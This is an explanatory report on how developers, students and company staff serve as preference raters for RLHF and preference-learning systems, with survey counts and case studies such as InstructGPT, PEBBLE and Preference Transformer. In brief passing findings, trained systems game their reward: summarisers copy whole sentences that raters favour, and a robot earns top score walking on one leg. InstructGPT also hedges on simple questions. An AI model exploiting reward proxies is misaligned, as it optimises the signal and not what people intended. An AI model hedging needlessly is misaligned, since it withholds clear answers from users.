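# When the researchers building an AI system are also its preference raters

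## How people's ratings shape an AI system, and where developers enter

People's choices between pairs of outputs help shape the behaviour of many AI systems. A person sees two summaries of the same article, or two clips of a simulated robot walking, and picks the better one. Developers can use thousands of these choices to train the system, and further choices to judge whether it succeeded. The people who choose are raters, though papers also call them annotators, labelers, teachers or evaluators.

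In much published research, the raters are also developers. A developer here is anyone who helps design or train the system, such as an author of the paper, a student on the project, or an employee of the company that builds it. Someone in both roles is a developer-rater. An outside rater had no part in building the system and has no working relationship with those who did.

Developers rely on people's choices because most of what they want from a system is hard to write down. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it. For example, most people can say which of two summaries they would rather read, even though few could write a formula for a good one.

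### From a choice to a behaviour

A preference label is the record of one such choice, or of a tie. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these labels to fit a reward model, which scores any output, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly.

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It ties the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B to the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

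P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If p is the observed share of raters who choose A over B, solving the formula for the fitted gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)). When 80% of raters choose A, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives about 2.20.

A computer finds the scores by trial and correction. Each label carries a penalty, which is small when the scores favour the chosen output and large when they favour the other one. With an 80/20 split, the average penalty per label is 0.69 for a gap of zero, 0.50 for a gap of 1.39, and 0.65 for a gap of 3. The penalty rises again at 3 because a wider gap increases the penalty on the 20% of labels that favoured the other output, so the computer settles on 1.39. The reward model is usually a neural network that takes the text or clip as input, so it can also score outputs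 that no rater saw.

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions, is a well-documented case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the starting model.

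In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues work out, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between their scores and β is how strongly training favours higher scores. With the gap of 1.39, a system that started out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving A four times as often as B at β = 1, 16 times as often at β = 2, and 64 times as often at β = 3. At that point the system almost always gives A, even though one rater in five did not share that preference. The same arithmetic applies to mistakes, so an error that looks minor in the reward model can grow large in the trained system.

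Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the labels directly, without a separate reward model, but this makes little difference here. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a paper on what role raters are supposed to play, Coyne (2026) extends almost all of the analysis to any method that trains on human preference data.

### The formula has no place for the rater

Each comparison used in the fitting consists of a prompt, two outputs and the winner, with no record of who chose. If one output wins 80% of the time, the fitted gap between their scores is 1.39, whether 80 out of 100 people preferred it or one tired author rated many near-identical pairs and chose the other output in a fifth of them.

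*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information of this kind, which affects the labels but never reaches the reward model. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises college applicants and whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which most harms the students who need it.

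Developers can be in the same position as those high-income customers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a chatbot's developers pick the terser of two answers 80% of the time, while its users pick it 40% of the time. The developers' labels put the terse answer 1.39 ahead. The users' labels put it 0.41 behind, so training on them pushes the chatbot toward longer answers instead. An equal mixture of the two gives a 60% share and a lead of 0.41, and the pooled share doesn't show that the two groups disagreed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot recover the mix of preferences among raters who differ, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more outputs. A team that records who gave each label can at least look for a split, but the standard procedure pools the labels anonymously.

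The mathematics alone cannot justify inferring "people prefer it" from "these raters preferred it." Halpern and colleagues list three ways a reward model must generalize: to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a wider population. More data of the same kind can help with the first two, but if all the labels come from four members of one laboratory, more labels from the same four will not help with the third.

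### Ratings that train and ratings that evaluate

Preference labels have two uses, and papers do not always distinguish them. Training ratings go into the reward model and change the system. Evaluation ratings come afterwards. Raters compare the finished system's outputs with those of a rival or an earlier version, and the researchers report how often the finished system won. The rater's task can be identical in both cases. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that companies that ask users to pick between two responses may train on the answers or only use them to compare models.

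Developers may supply the training ratings, the evaluation ratings, both or neither, and the combination affects what the evaluation results mean. If students train a robot on their own labels and strangers then judge its gait, the evaluation measures how much strangers like the way it walks. A high win rate when the students do both jobs shows that the robot learned what the students like.

The difficulty also arises when the raters are hired from outside. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) bought ratings for both training and evaluation from one labeling firm, Scale AI. They called this arrangement "perilous" because it could show that the model had fitted these raters' judgements, but not that those judgements captured what the researchers cared about. For example, the trained summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the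 article, and the hired raters preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The team suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick check for accuracy.

Ouyang and colleagues guarded against part of this by hiring a second group of raters who had produced no training labels. They also told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The project's training and evaluation labels therefore measure different things, even where the same person made both.

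### Five ways in for developers' judgement

The simplest way for developers to shape the ratings is to rate the outputs themselves. For instance, a doctoral student who built a walking controller might watch 300 pairs of clips and pick the better gait in each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) found labeling arrangements ranging from feedback by a study's own authors to small in-person studies and large remote ones. Author feedback is not rare. Of the 45 studies surveyed in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024), fewer than half had tested their method with human participants other than the authors.

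Developers also make reference labels, often called gold labels, which they use to test, train or select other raters. For example, a team might label 50 pairs of responses itself and hire only applicants who match it on at least 40. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar. They labeled a set of texts for sensitive content, ranked a set of responses, and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time on each task, alongside other criteria. The contractors who produced all the later labels were therefore people whose judgement already resembled the researchers'.

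"Gold" reference labels are less reliable than the name suggests. Ziegler and colleagues gave their labeling firm about 100 example comparisons, but when the researchers chose the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired raters 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) used easier two-way choices, where guessing gives 50%, and reports that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons the researchers had discussed, but this doesn't show whether readers outside the project would share their view.

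Developers also shape ratings through the instructions they give raters, which might say, for example, that the shorter of two correct answers is better. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's raters and settled borderline cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer, and they suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. When a language model does the rating instead of a person, someone still has to write the rules it applies.

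Developers may provide no ratings for training and judge only the finished system. Two of them might read 100 pairs of answers, each with one from the old chatbot and one from the new, and report that the new one won 63 times. Their preferences then affect the published result but not the system. The reliability of that result depends heavily on blinding, which means hiding from the raters which system produced which answer. Blinding is difficult when the raters have spent months reading one system's prose and may recognize it.

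Developers shape the system least visibly when they rate nothing themselves and instead write a simulated teacher, a program that produces preference labels from a reward function they already have. For example, the program might always pick the clip in which the robot covers more ground. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard set of tests that use simulated teachers. The basic teacher adds up the reward over each clip and picks the clip with the larger total. Others imitate human failings, for example by reversing one label in ten or giving more weight to the end of the clip. Researchers like simulated teachers because they produce labels immediately and the known reward function lets researchers measure exactly how well the system did. The learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested often did poorly when the teacher could give wrong labels.

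A simulated teacher's judgements come from a reward function. Lee and colleagues took theirs from existing robot benchmarks, so the benchmarks' designers had decided what counted as good walking, and the developers selected that definition. Such a substitute for human judgement can miss what people want even on a simple task. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to write cheerful text using scores from a program that had learned to recognise positive product reviews, and another using 5,000 human comparisons. Human raters preferred the second model's text 77% of the time.

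### Authors, students and company staff

Developers who act as raters differ from other raters in what they know and what they stand to gain. An author knows the hypothesis and which method is supposed to win, and can often tell the two methods' outputs apart at a glance. An author also benefits most directly from a good result, through a publication. But authors understand the intended task at least as well as anyone, and they have good reason to label carefully.

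Students and colleagues in the same laboratory usually know less about the experiment, though perhaps enough from group meetings to guess which result the researchers hope for. They also benefit less directly, through a supervisor's goodwill or a favour that a labmate will return. Some never worked on the system, so they are not strictly developers, but they are not outside raters either because they work alongside the people who built it.

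Company staff know things that academics seldom do, such as what the product is for, what customers complain about and what company policy forbids. Their salaries, and sometimes their shares, depend on the company's success, but an employee from another department may have no stake in whether version 12 beats version 11. Staff can also shape a system without rating anything. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees. The model trained on these users' prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the waitlist biased the pool of users towards the company's own networks.

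Hired contractors belong to none of these groups and gain nothing in particular if the system turns out well. But keeping their jobs may depend on agreeing with the developers' reference labels, which would also push their ratings toward the developers' views.

### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether a system that learns from its own developers picks up preferences nearly everyone would endorse or the tastes of a few specialists. The two may hardly differ for a robot that must walk without falling over, but they could differ a great deal for the tone of a chatbot's answer to a grieving user.

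They also disagree about whether another team with other raters, or the same team a month later, could repeat such results. Outsiders can rarely check this. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

The remaining dispute is over what a paper may claim. A set of labels may support the claim that a method can learn from a person's choices without supporting the claim that people prefer the resulting system. Ouyang and colleagues made the narrow claim that their technique can align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application. They expressly declined to say that researchers, hired raters or customers were the right group.

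## How often developers are the raters in published work

At least four research teams have counted who supplied the human judgements in published AI papers. Across their surveys, the share of cases in which authors did the judging ranged from under a tenth to nearly a third. Much of this variation comes from what each team counted as judging and how it interpreted vague sentences such as "we labeled the data." The teams mostly looked for authors, and none set out to count developer-raters as such, so they usually put students or employees who rated outputs but weren't authors in another category.

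### Surveys of preference learning

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* includes the survey closest to this question. Muslimani and Taylor examined how often researchers test preference-learning methods on real people. They searched Google for papers on the topic and went through papers that cite two influential studies, from 2017 and 2021. They included conference, journal and workshop papers, but excluded purely theoretical work, papers available only on the preprint server arXiv, and anything about language models or other large general-purpose models. Their final list has 45 studies from 2012 to 2024, many of them about robots.

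For each of the 45 studies, they recorded whether people who were not authors had taken part. The answer was yes for 22 and no for 23. In those 23, the authors may have labeled the clips themselves, or a simulated teacher may have produced every label. The B-Pref benchmark, which uses simulated teachers, is among them. Muslimani and Taylor describe simulated teachers as a common way to evaluate these methods, so such papers probably make up a good part of the group, but the published table doesn't separate them. Authors were therefore the only human raters in at most 23 of the 45 studies (51%), and the true share could be far lower.

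A "yes" in the table doesn't guarantee outside raters either, since a labmate counts as a non-author and the authors may have rated alongside the participants. Only 9 of the 22 studies with participants (41%) included anyone who was not an expert. Muslimani and Taylor judged that none gave sufficient information about participants' gender, ethnicity or education. The groups were also small, with a median of 19 people among the 18 studies that gave a number. Six studies had ten or fewer.

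The table also mistakenly lists a 2023 paper by Katherine Metcalf and colleagues in both groups, so there are 44 distinct papers. If that paper belongs in the "yes" group, 22 of the 44, exactly half, had participants other than the authors. If it belongs in the "no" group, 21 did, or 48%. "About half" is therefore a safer summary than Muslimani and Taylor's "fewer than half," though the practical conclusion hardly changes.

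The survey leaves out language models, where preference labels now reach the most people. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) covered that area up to February 2023 in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*. They searched paper titles in arXiv and the main archive of language-processing research, then added relevant papers from the reference lists. Of the 95 papers they collected on human preferences and values in language systems, they reported that "at least 13" relied on their own authors for a variety of tasks.

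The 13 papers are 26% of the 50 papers in the review that used human feedback to train large language models. They would be 14% of all 95 papers reviewed, but the 26% figure excludes the other 45 because they either dealt with older kinds of model or did something else, such as predicting people's values from their social media posts.

In most of those 13 papers, though, the authors didn't rate anything. Some wrote example instructions from which a model generated more training data. Others wrote prompts, chose discussion topics, devised ethical scenarios or put together tasks for crowdworkers. In one case the authors wrote the "constitution", a list of principles that an AI rater then applied. Developers' judgement can enter a system in all these ways, but only three of the 13 papers are on the list because authors carried out an evaluation. A footnote adds a paper by Jérémy Scheurer and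 colleagues, in which two authors gave the feedback and two others judged the results. That makes four papers out of 50, or 8%, with authors in something like the rater's role. Of those four, Kirk and colleagues describe only Scheurer's as having authors supply feedback for training.

Even this count is a minimum. The InstructGPT paper and the 2019 paper by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues are both among the 50, but neither is among the 13, although both teams made reference labels. Kirk and colleagues seem to have recorded authors' more visible contributions, and they didn't list making reference labels as a task. They also often had little information, since only nine of the 50 papers documented their workforce well.

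### Surveys of labeling in general

Preference ratings are one small part of the human labeling that AI research depends on. Researchers also ask people whether a tweet is hateful or whether a medical image shows a tumour. These tasks usually assume a correct answer, so an author who labels tweets isn't necessarily imposing a preference. Surveys of such work are still useful because they show how readily researchers do their own labeling and how often they disclose it.

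Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, examined 164 papers that seemed to use machine learning to classify Twitter data. Most came from a random sample of arXiv papers, and the rest from a database of peer-reviewed publications. The team found 74 papers whose researchers had obtained new labels from people, and recorded who the labelers were:

| Source of the labels | Papers | Share |
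|---|---|---|
| The paper's authors | 22 | 30% |
| No information | 18 | 24% |
| Experts or professionals | 16 | 22% |
| Crowdworkers | 11 | 15% |
| Other | 7 | 9% |

Authors were the largest single group, with twice as many papers as crowdworkers, but that result depends partly on a coding rule. When a paper said something like "we labeled" without giving details, Geiger and colleagues counted the authors as the labelers. That is reasonable, but "we" can also include a research assistant whom the authors paid or thanked in a footnote. A stricter rule would move some of the 22 papers into the "no information" row.

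The share could also be higher than 30%, because 18 papers don't identify their labelers. It stays at 30% if authors labeled the data in none of those papers and rises to 40 of 74, or 54%, if they did so in all of them. If the 18 resemble the papers that identified their labelers, the best estimate is 22 of 56, or 39%.

A year later, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, repeated the exercise across many disciplines. They randomly sampled 200 peer-reviewed papers published between 2013 and 2018 in the life sciences, physical sciences, and social sciences and humanities. Only 45 involved new human labels, mainly because many researchers reused existing datasets or labeled their data automatically. Authors did the labeling in 10 of the 45 papers (22%), and another 19 (42%) did not identify the labelers. No paper reported using a crowdwork platform.

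The lower share of author labeling in the 2021 study may not reflect a real difference. The samples are small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 41% for the Twitter papers and from about 12% to 36% for the broader set. The shares are also nearly equal when counting only papers that identified their labelers. Authors did the labeling in 39% of those Twitter papers and 38% of those in the broader set.

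The most recent and by far the largest count, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), gives a much lower figure. It covers 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025, drawn from the main conferences and one journal in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can process human language. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read the papers and fill in a standard form for each task that people had performed. A paper in which some people wrote summaries and others rated them would get two forms. Authors performed 251 of the 2,667 tasks, or 9.4%.

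The gap between 9% and 30% is partly because Geiger and colleagues counted papers, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted tasks, and a paper can contain several. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if each of the 251 tasks came from a different paper, authors would have performed a task in only 16% of the 1,603 papers.

The team's search method could explain more of the gap. The team searched titles and abstracts for 34 keywords, including "Amazon Mechanical Turk", "Prolific", "crowdworker" and "student worker." Researchers who hire people through such platforms may well mention it in an abstract, while researchers who rated 100 outputs themselves have little reason to. No keyword on the list refers to authors. The search may therefore have missed a disproportionate number of author-rated papers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their collection with a random sample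 from the same venues and found that most differences were modest. Statistically significant differences averaged about five percentage points, which would be a large error for a figure of 9%, and a few were as large as 16 or 18.

Only 353 of the 2,667 tasks (13%) involved preferences, meaning that people compared or ranked items. The published figures don't show who did the comparing, so we can't tell from the survey whether authors rate pairs of outputs more or less often than they do other labeling. Kunilovskaya and colleagues report that authors did less of the work in papers on subjective and social topics, such as hate speech, humour and political stance. If preference ratings follow the same pattern, the overall figure would overstate how often authors supply them, though many preference tasks concern the fluency or accuracy of a text rather than a social judgement.

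### Has the practice become more common?

The survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues covers enough years to show a change. Their appendix compares tasks published in the four years up to 2021 with tasks from the four years after:

| Who performed the task | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 51 (6.7%) | 200 (10.5%) |
| Crowdworkers | 358 (46.7%) | 476 (25.0%) |
| Another specified group, such as students, experts, colleagues or hired assistants | 247 (32.2%) | 1,009 (53.1%) |
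| A mixture of groups | 10 (1.3%) | 59 (3.1%) |
| Not reported | 100 (13.1%) | 157 (8.3%) |
| All tasks | 766 | 1,901 |

Authors' share rose by more than half, while crowdworkers' share fell by nearly half. This may be because the work has become harder. The share of tasks that required no special knowledge fell from 59% to 32%, and the share that experts performed rose from 19% to 37%. A crowdworker can say which of two headlines is catchier, but may struggle to judge a mathematical argument or code. However, some author-labeled tasks probably count towards both the authors' and the experts' increases, because the form's instructions gave NLP researchers as an example of experts.

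The increase may also come from better reporting. Between the two periods, the share of tasks with no stated source fell by almost five points, while the share attributed to authors rose by almost four. If authors had done most of the earlier unattributed tasks themselves and researchers later became more willing to say so, the authors' share would rise without any change in who did the rating.

The measurement is another weak point. To check the language model, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had people fill in the same form for 72 tasks in 41 papers. When two people independently recorded who had performed a task, they agreed 66% of the time. The language model agreed with the final human answer 59% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the model scored 0.38 on this question, well below its average of 0.61 across all questions.

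An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect the trend. Suppose authors perform 10% of tasks in both periods, and the model recognises 80% of those cases. If it also wrongly credits authors with 1% of all other tasks, the measured share is 8.9%. If papers become harder to interpret and it wrongly credits authors with 5% of other tasks, the measured share becomes 12.5%. The measured share would then rise by 3.6 points, about as much as in the table, without any change in what researchers did. There is no specific evidence that this happened, but a shift of four points is small compared with the known error rate.

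Muslimani and Taylor's list allows a rough comparison with work outside language research. Four of the five entries from before 2021 had participants other than the authors, compared with 18 of the 40 from 2021 onwards, including 5 of the 14 from 2024. These numbers are too small, and the search too informal, to establish a trend. They also don't show whether authors or simulated teachers replaced outside participants, though a shift to simulated teachers would fit the arrival of B-Pref in 2021. The list gives no sign that testing with people from outside the author team became standard as the field grew.

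### Students, colleagues and employees

None of these surveys can separate students and employees who worked on a system from true outsiders.

In the survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, more than half of the tasks from 2022 to 2025 (1,009 of 1,901) fall into a category for other specified groups of raters. This category covers both a colleague from the same laboratory as a paper's authors, who may have strong ties to the project, and a retired judge hired for legal expertise, who may have none. It has grown much faster than the category for authors, so the shift away from crowdworkers has mostly been towards people whose relationship to the developers is unknown.

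The share of recent tasks in which developers did the rating is therefore very uncertain. It is 10.5% if every student, colleague and expert was an outsider and authors performed none of the mixed or unreported tasks. It is 75% if developers performed every task that wasn't crowdsourced. Neither extreme is realistic. Many tasks involve building a dataset, with no system to rate, and many of the students and experts surely had no part in the research beyond labeling. But the survey data can't narrow the range much.

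Other coding schemes have the same gap. Geiger and colleagues classified labelers as "experts or professionals" whenever a paper claimed they had relevant qualifications, and accepted those claims without checking them. In one paper, the experts were students who could read both English and Hindi. Their fluency qualified them to label bilingual tweets, but it doesn't show whether they also helped build the classifier.

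It was natural for the researchers behind these surveys to do their own labeling, because they knew the categories best and were willing to spend many hours reading papers. In both studies that Geiger led, the labelers were Geiger and a group of undergraduates, who received course credit and became co-authors. Two co-authors coded the papers for Kirk and colleagues. The 12 people who made the reference labels for Kunilovskaya and colleagues included co-authors, and the team then used those labels to choose among six language models. Geiger's teams found the work hard even for people who had helped design the questions. In the 2021 study, all the labelers initially agreed on who had labeled a paper's data only 44% of the time, and they settled the remaining cases through discussion.

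### How much papers leave out

Every estimate so far depends on what researchers chose to report. The share with no information about who did the labeling ranges from 8% of recent NLP tasks to 42% of the papers in the 2021 study. Teams that did their own rating are probably more likely to leave this information out. Two researchers who compared 100 outputs in an afternoon may see nothing worth reporting, whereas a team that hired 40 contractors has a budget to explain and often an ethics review to describe.

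Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that researchers describe their raters in less detail when the raters are judging a system's outputs than when they are building a dataset. The difference persisted throughout the eight years and held after the team accounted for year of publication. Roughly half of all the tasks involved judging outputs, and these ratings often support claims that a new system beats an older one. The team raises the possibility that authors who act as raters "may remain systematically underreported in this setting." They have no direct evidence of this, because when a paper doesn't describe its raters, readers can't tell whether the authors were among them. If the team is right, the known cases of author rating are least complete for evaluation, where author rating matters most.

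One attempt to improve matters has had unclear results. In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs most of the venues in the survey, introduced a checklist that asks authors to reflect on their data, their use of human labelers and the ethics of their work. To see whether reporting improved, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score:

score = details reported / details that apply

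The details include how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them and settled disagreements, and whether the participants were trained or paid. The team adjusted the list to each task, so it didn't penalise a paper for leaving out agreement between raters if there was only one rater, for example. If 12 details apply to a task and the paper gives six, the task scores 0.5.

They then fitted a trend to the scores from 2018 to 2021, extended it past 2022, and compared it with the actual scores. Scores had been climbing steadily before the checklist. They rose slightly in 2022 and continued to improve afterwards, but more slowly than the earlier trend. The team found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement.

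This doesn't show that the checklist failed. The extended trend is a weak guide because it rests on only four years of data, and scores can't keep rising at the same pace forever. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also point out that NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, so authors may have changed their habits before the official start date. Reporting at three of the largest conferences became more similar after 2022, possibly because the checklist helped the weaker ones catch up. The slowdown appeared in both dataset papers and evaluation papers, so the growing number of evaluations can't fully explain it.

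Across the whole period, researchers gave some indication for 90% of tasks of how they had recruited raters. They reported whether raters had received any training for only 19%, and published usable instructions for 34%. A reader can therefore usually learn that "students" or "experts" did the rating, but often can't learn what the researchers told them beforehand.

### What the counts support

The evidence shows that authors regularly do their own labeling. It happens in a sizeable minority of papers across many disciplines, and even the lowest estimate is about one NLP task in ten. It is much less certain how often authors supply preference labels in particular. In the survey of robotics and related work, they did so in at most about half of the papers, with no useful lower limit. In the survey of language models, they did so in at least four of 50 papers, and the search for that survey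 ended in February 2023, only a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

None of these numbers measures what AI companies do internally. An employee who rated outputs for a published paper would be counted under "another specified group" in the survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, and as an ordinary participant in the one by Muslimani and Taylor. Most company ratings probably never appear in a paper. If 50 employees spent a week comparing two versions of a chatbot and the company released the one they preferred, their ratings would influence what the public uses, but a survey of publications would not include them.

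Companies may also differ from academic researchers in how often they rate outputs themselves. They can afford to hire many contractors, which should reduce their need to do so. But they also have many employees available and good reasons to keep an unreleased model away from outsiders, which could lead them to use their own staff. Without records from the companies, there is no good way to tell which matters more.

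## Systems rated by their own authors, students and company staff

Surveys can show only how often authors rate their own systems. Individual papers and company statements give more detail, including how many labels the developers supplied and whether the ratings were used to train the system or evaluate it. The academic cases date from 2017 to 2023, and the company cases from 2023 and 2025. The academic cases show how the practice took hold, but they are a weak guide to what laboratories do in 2026.

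### Authors teaching simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. Contractors made the choices for most tasks, and members of the team made them for the rest.

The contractors worked on standard benchmark tasks, such as making a simulated robot run or winning at Pong. They weren't familiar with the simulated environments or the algorithm, and the team gave them a short description of each task. Each robot task took 700 human comparisons and each Atari game took 5,500. An author labeled two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The tasks already had reward functions, which the team hid from the learning system and used afterwards to score it, so the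 raters' opinions affected the training but not the scoring. The robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the reward functions themselves. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, the system that learned from human labels never got past the first level.

Authors supplied the labels for three behaviours that had no reward function. They used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do backflips one after another, 800 to teach a running robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a third system to keep level with other cars in the driving game Enduro. Each robot took less than an hour of an author's time. The team had no reward function to score the results against and reported no ratings of them. It described what the systems had learned and published videos.

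Blinding hardly matters for training ratings of this kind, because both clips in a pair came from the same learning system and an author had no rival method to mark down. The concern is that an author may not be a typical rater. Someone who understands the algorithm may know which early twitch could develop into a backflip, and may label more consistently than a stranger would.

The paper's abstract says the method learns from "(non-expert) human preferences", and the contractors' work supports that description for the benchmark tasks. The backflip shows only that the method's designers could use it to teach something new. The contractors' instructions include a rule for the Enduro task of staying level with other cars, so the team may have tried or planned to use contractors there, but the paper credits the labels for that task to the authors.

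The contractors' labels also reflected some of the developers' judgement. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked much better than labels from a simulated teacher. Christiano and colleagues thought this was because they had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) taught Hopper to do a backflip with only 50 comparisons. Their system first explored on its own, which gave the rater more varied clips to judge, and it re-scored all its past experience whenever the reward model changed. The authors again served as the human trainers, though they don't specify how many of the three took part. They also used 50 comparisons to teach a cart to swing a pole, and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. As in 2017, the evidence that the robots learned these behaviours consists of videos and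 the authors' descriptions.

It is unclear how much of the 18-fold drop from 900 comparisons to 50 came from the algorithm, because different people did the labeling, they may have had different standards for a finished backflip, and neither team reported looking for the smallest number that would work. PEBBLE's benchmark tests are better evidence because they used a simulated teacher, which held the rater constant. With 1,400 labels on walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched a system that could see the reward function. The team's version of the 2017 method fell short of its own counterpart that could see the reward function, even with as many as 2,100 labels.

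In another PEBBLE experiment, a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's reward function earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. Another robot, trained on 200 comparisons by the authors, walked on both legs. Few people would disagree with the authors about which gait was better.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel also described their benchmark results as a step towards "anyone (non-experts included)" being able to teach robots. But every label came from an author or a simulated teacher, so the study didn't test whether a non-expert could teach the system.

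### When the same authors train and evaluate

In the robot studies of 2017 and 2021, authors supplied training labels but no formal evaluation ratings. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), its authors supplied both. The paper introduced a new kind of reward model that takes into account what happened earlier in a clip and gives more weight to important moments, such as a robot falling over. Standard reward models score each moment separately and add up the scores.

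The authors labeled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips for each dataset. They explained that rating robot control requires knowledge of the field, that training other people to do it takes substantial effort, and that crowdworkers' labels can be noisy. They thought a test with crowdworkers would be interesting and left it for later.

They trained the new reward model and two older kinds on the same labels, so they could not give their own model better data. But the labels could still suit one model more than another. The paper's results with a simulated teacher are a partial check on this. The table shows average scores, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's performance. The "model with memory" is an older design that also considers earlier moments but weights them all equally.

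| Task and source of labels | Standard model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, simulated teacher | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze, authors | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping, simulated teacher | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping, authors | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |

On walking and hopping, Preference Transformer scored about five points below the model with memory when the simulated teacher did the labeling, but almost 13 points above it when the authors did. Its lead in the maze also grew with the authors' labels, from 11 points to 25. Scores on some hopping tasks varied widely between training runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

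The authors' explanation is that people notice context that simulated teachers miss. In one example, the simulated teacher preferred a clip in which the robot had flipped over but was closer to the goal, while the human rater chose the other clip. The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the authors' labels are a fairer test than the simulated ones.

The authors may also have paid more attention to context than other people would, since they had built a model to capture it. The written instructions also encouraged this by telling raters to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it was nearer the goal than the other robot. Labels from people who had never heard of the project could help distinguish between these explanations, particularly if those people were asked only which robot was doing better.

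The authors then evaluated the trained robots in the maze. In each of 40 trials, they watched two runs by robots that had learned from different reward models and chose the better one. They hid which model was behind each run, and they preferred the robots that had learned from Preference Transformer. They concluded that Preference Transformer was "more aligned with human preferences", although they had measured only their own preferences.

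They also skipped any pair in which both robots failed equally. In the hardest maze, the Preference Transformer robots scored about 20 and those using the model with memory scored 0. If these scores are close to success rates, the Preference Transformer robots failed about four times in five and the others failed every time. With the joint failures left out, the Preference Transformer robots would win nearly every remaining comparison, so a reader who saw only the win rate could greatly overestimate how often they solved the maze.

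### Authors and students judging text

Text is harder to evaluate than a robot's walk because there is usually no reward function for it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) asked whether written comments could teach a model more efficiently than choices between two outputs. Members of their own team made all the human judgements.

The researchers had InstructGPT summarise 100 Reddit posts. Two authors wrote comments on the summaries, saying for instance that a summary had left out how long a couple had been together. InstructGPT then produced 20 revisions in response to each comment. A program picked the revision closest in meaning to each comment, and the team trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the 100 selected revisions.

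Two other authors, who had written none of the comments, ranked the revisions against the original summaries. They preferred the revisions 67% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. These two judged only the revisions that became training data, although the review by Kirk and colleagues describes the study's evaluation in terms of them. A single author judged the finished model, comparing its summaries of 100 new posts with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts, and preferred the model's 51% of the time.

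The paper's conclusion that the model reached "roughly human-level summarization ability" is based on that 51%. The standard error was five percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 41% to 61%. This interval covers only the uncertainty from using 100 posts, not the chance that this author's taste in summaries was unusual.

The author may well have preferred more detail than most readers do. Several of the comments printed in the paper are requests for more information, and the prompt that produced the summaries described an excellent one as "coherent, accurate, concise, and detailed." Someone who had worked on the project would probably share that standard. Reddit users often write short, casual summaries, which would rate poorly by that standard.

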